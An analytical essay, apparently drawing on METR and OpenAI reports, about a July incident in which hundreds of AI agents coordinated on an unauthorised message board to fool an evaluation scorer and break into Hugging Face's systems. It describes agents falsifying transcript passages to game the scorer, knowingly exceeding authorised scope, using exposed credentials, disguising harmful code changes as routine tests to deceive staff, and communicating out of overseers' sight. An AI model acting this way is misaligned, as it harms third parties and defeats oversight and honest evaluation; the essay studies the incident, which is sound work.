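At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain passages that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, meant to fool the scorer, not people. METR may have missed subtler changes. These are unlikely to change conclusions based on over a thousand transcripts, but they could mislead an investigator who relied on a single one.

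### Coordination

METR counted about 19,000 questions or requests on the board and nearly 25,000 messages addressed to a particular agent. These show only that agents were signalling.

Some recipients clearly responded to messages. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents' reasoning refers directly to these messages and their actions fit that reasoning, which is evidence that the messages changed their decisions. Replaying the decisions without the veto or the "GO" would test this.

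METR also traced assignments from agent to agent. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its recipients often passed work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

The agents also developed shared rules, using "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown and waited for objections before restoring it. The rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody answered, and OpenAI quotes a complaint that others had ignored requests to pause.

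The agents' use of mailboxes shows how hard it can be to separate imitation from a common cause. On July 9, an agent created a place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. Both were reacting to a board that had become too crowded, which is enough to explain the match. The idea did later spread by imitation, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and decided to adopt the new convention. Meanwhile, the second inventor had tried to write to a colleague's mailbox but found none, so it posted in the usual place. Its choice depended on what the colleague did, as David Lewis's account of convention would predict.

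Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Agents shut down after submitting an answer, so none could see how the scorer would treat it. Several set up experiments that would send the result to the board after they shut down. Another agent agreed to a risky test, tried to postpone it and came under pressure to keep its promise. It reasoned that the group's gain would outweigh its own loss, though METR isn't certain that it carried out the test.

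These sacrifices look less generous because many volunteers thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed the experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. The volunteers' actions still count as coordination, generous or not, because they acted on what others asked for or needed.

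In its technical report, OpenAI says that it trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that agents had access to an earlier unintended board during some of this training. OpenAI believes that the habit of using side channels came from training for legitimate teamwork. This shared training could explain why so many agents were ready to join in, but it can't explain why a particular agent waited when another posted "HOLD". The term "coordination" is therefore well supported for the work on the board.

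The label is less useful for explaining why 700 agents joined the attack. METR had its analysis agents tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. They tagged information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for 97 agents, an assignment or division of labour for 25, and helping peers for 21. METR did not check the tags closely. If the tags are roughly right, most agents learned of an opportunity from the board and pursued it for a reason that nearly all of them shared.

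We also don't know how likely an agent was to join the attack without the board. METR reports that over 90% of 533 agents quickly took part, but it counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

### Composition

The agents divided the work without a person telling them how. The board's founder was running short of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became the coordinator that METR traced, and assigned different agents to three approaches to fooling the scorer. During the attack, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to what they called "lanes". OpenAI adds that some agents looked for weaknesses, some searched for credentials and others handled communication.

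Much of the result was therefore compositional. When one agent posted a discovery and others used it, the discoverer didn't need to respond to them. An experimenter could probably get the same result by giving the later agents a recorded copy of the post.

Other work depended on exchanges in both directions. At least a dozen agents offered suggestions and files for one volunteer's experiment on the scorer, and the volunteer's final version revealed part of the command that ran it. This work involved both composition and coordination. The planning was imperfect, since the main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

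### Emergence

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached working alone. If that is right, those results are emergent in the broad sense. But METR acknowledges that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

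Neither report includes a matched solo baseline. One such baseline would give 1,200 isolated agents the same tasks and budgets. Another would give a single agent the combined budget and let it keep notes between runs. METR couldn't query the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so outsiders can't run either comparison on the model that did most of the work.

The version with 1,200 isolated agents matters because single agents made several of the key discoveries. One agent found both the first working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way into Hugging Face's systems, although a request on the board had prompted its search. As in the earlier calculation about rare behaviour, 1,200 agents might have made these discoveries without any contact. Agents also had some of the same ideas independently. The founder of the main board didn't know that another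 board already existed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run in May had already used someone else's exposed credentials to look for a file on Hugging Face, so unauthorised use of the platform was not unique to the July group.

The experiments on the scorer are the strongest evidence for broad emergence because they don't rely on an estimate of difficulty. An agent that shuts down on submission can't learn the result of its experiment, but a group can. This still depends on the baseline, since a single agent that kept notes between runs could also learn from its earlier submissions.

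Neither report describes an experiment that could establish emergence in the narrow sense, but two accidental events come close to one. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased the existing board. Testing resumed the next day, and agents had new boards by July 8. Their communication evidently didn't depend on the old messages, but they still had a usable channel, so we don't know what they would have done without one.

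Early on July 12, many agents stopped running, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This drop is weak evidence that the attack depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary participants also stopped and the attack had found little of use about the scorer.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that each agent's setup also influenced its behaviour. When agents ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. The July agents all lacked those protections, which was a shared cause of their willingness to attack.

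The board's holds, mailboxes and chains of assignments are emergent in the narrow sense, because they consist of agents responding to one another and no designer planned them. The attack as a whole is plausibly emergent in the same sense, but this is untested. Measured by test scores, the group did no better than an agent that submitted its flag on the first day.

### Collusion

The agents broke rules set by two companies. OpenAI's instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart so it could test each one alone. Hugging Face had not authorised them to enter its systems.

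Many of the agents knew that they were exceeding their task. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but the transcripts METR read are evidence against this as a general claim. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found them often. It found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of the task. These samples are better evidence that many of the agents knew than that all 700 did.

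METR searched all the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered reporting the others' behaviour to a person, and none that did. In Google DeepMind's study, by contrast, one of the whistleblowers filed a report. However, OpenAI describes a few agents that refused to take part, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

"Attempted collusion against the evaluation" fits the evidence better than "collusion", because the agents expected to help one another pass but their scores didn't improve. OpenAI was entitled to have the agents work independently, much as a school is entitled to have students answer exams separately. Hugging Face was the victim of a coordinated attack, but the agents owed it no independence or loyalty.

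Hammond and colleagues' broad definition covers the case even without any gain, but Reid and colleagues' definition excludes it because all the agents acted for OpenAI. If a definition also requires intent, the label is harder to establish, because the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and a researcher told METR that in some cases OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. It was outside METR's remit to determine whether that training explains their obedience.

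### Hidden communication

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) refers to a "secret messaging board". OpenAI had not authorised the board, and one agent called it a "covert mailbox". But most of the messages METR quotes are in abbreviated English, and anyone who opened the right part of the package store could read them. The first message included the words "HELP" and "SEEK_IDEA". Agents started each message with "zz", apparently to put it at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order.

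Many entries looked like gibberish because the agents had split files into pieces and encoded them to fit. METR reassembled and decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. Only 28 of those were in a format associated with encryption, which hides a file's contents but not the fact that it was sent.

An internal team at OpenAI also noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and on June 27 responders linked suspicious traffic to a test whose agents were using one. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The board went unrecognised largely because incident responders didn't understand its importance.

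The agents did hide some of their actions. For instance, they described harmful changes to Hugging Face's code as routine tests. That was deception aimed at the platform's staff or its automatic checks, which is different from agents communicating with each other in secret code.

Neither report describes a test for hidden codes, so the 70,000 messages could contain one. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model with similar tasks. A partner–outsider test could check this. If a fresh copy with the same task understood the messages equally well, they would be shorthand that the copies shared rather than a private code.

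### What "swarm", "tribe" and "colluded" add

OpenAI says that agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", and it uses both words in its own account. METR puts "swarm" in quotation marks and mostly writes that agents coordinated or collaborated. Each of the words below implies more than coordination or collaboration.

| Word | What it adds to "the agents coordinated" | Evidence |
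|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Many similar units organised themselves without leaders | Nearly all ran on one model, but some assigned work to others |
| Collective | They had a common purpose | Many helped their peers, but some got in each other's way and a few refused to take part |
| Tribe | Members were loyal to one another and kept outsiders away | Agents often helped strangers, and any agent that found the board could post |
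| Secret | They concealed the board | It was unauthorised, but staff had noticed such activity and the messages were mostly readable |
| Colluded | They gained by breaking a rule or betraying someone | Many knowingly broke rules, but their scores didn't improve |

Longer phrases can also add claims. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) says the agents appeared to decide on their own that working together would be faster. That suggests a joint decision, but METR describes a single request for help that other agents found and answered, and OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate.

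Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, an article about the two reports, says that METR called the communication between agents "extraordinarily complex", but METR was describing the attack. An attack can have complex technical steps even if the messages between agents are simple requests and announcements. METR does use the word "colluding", but about its own analysis. It feared that reading the transcripts might make GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to side with the agents it was studying.
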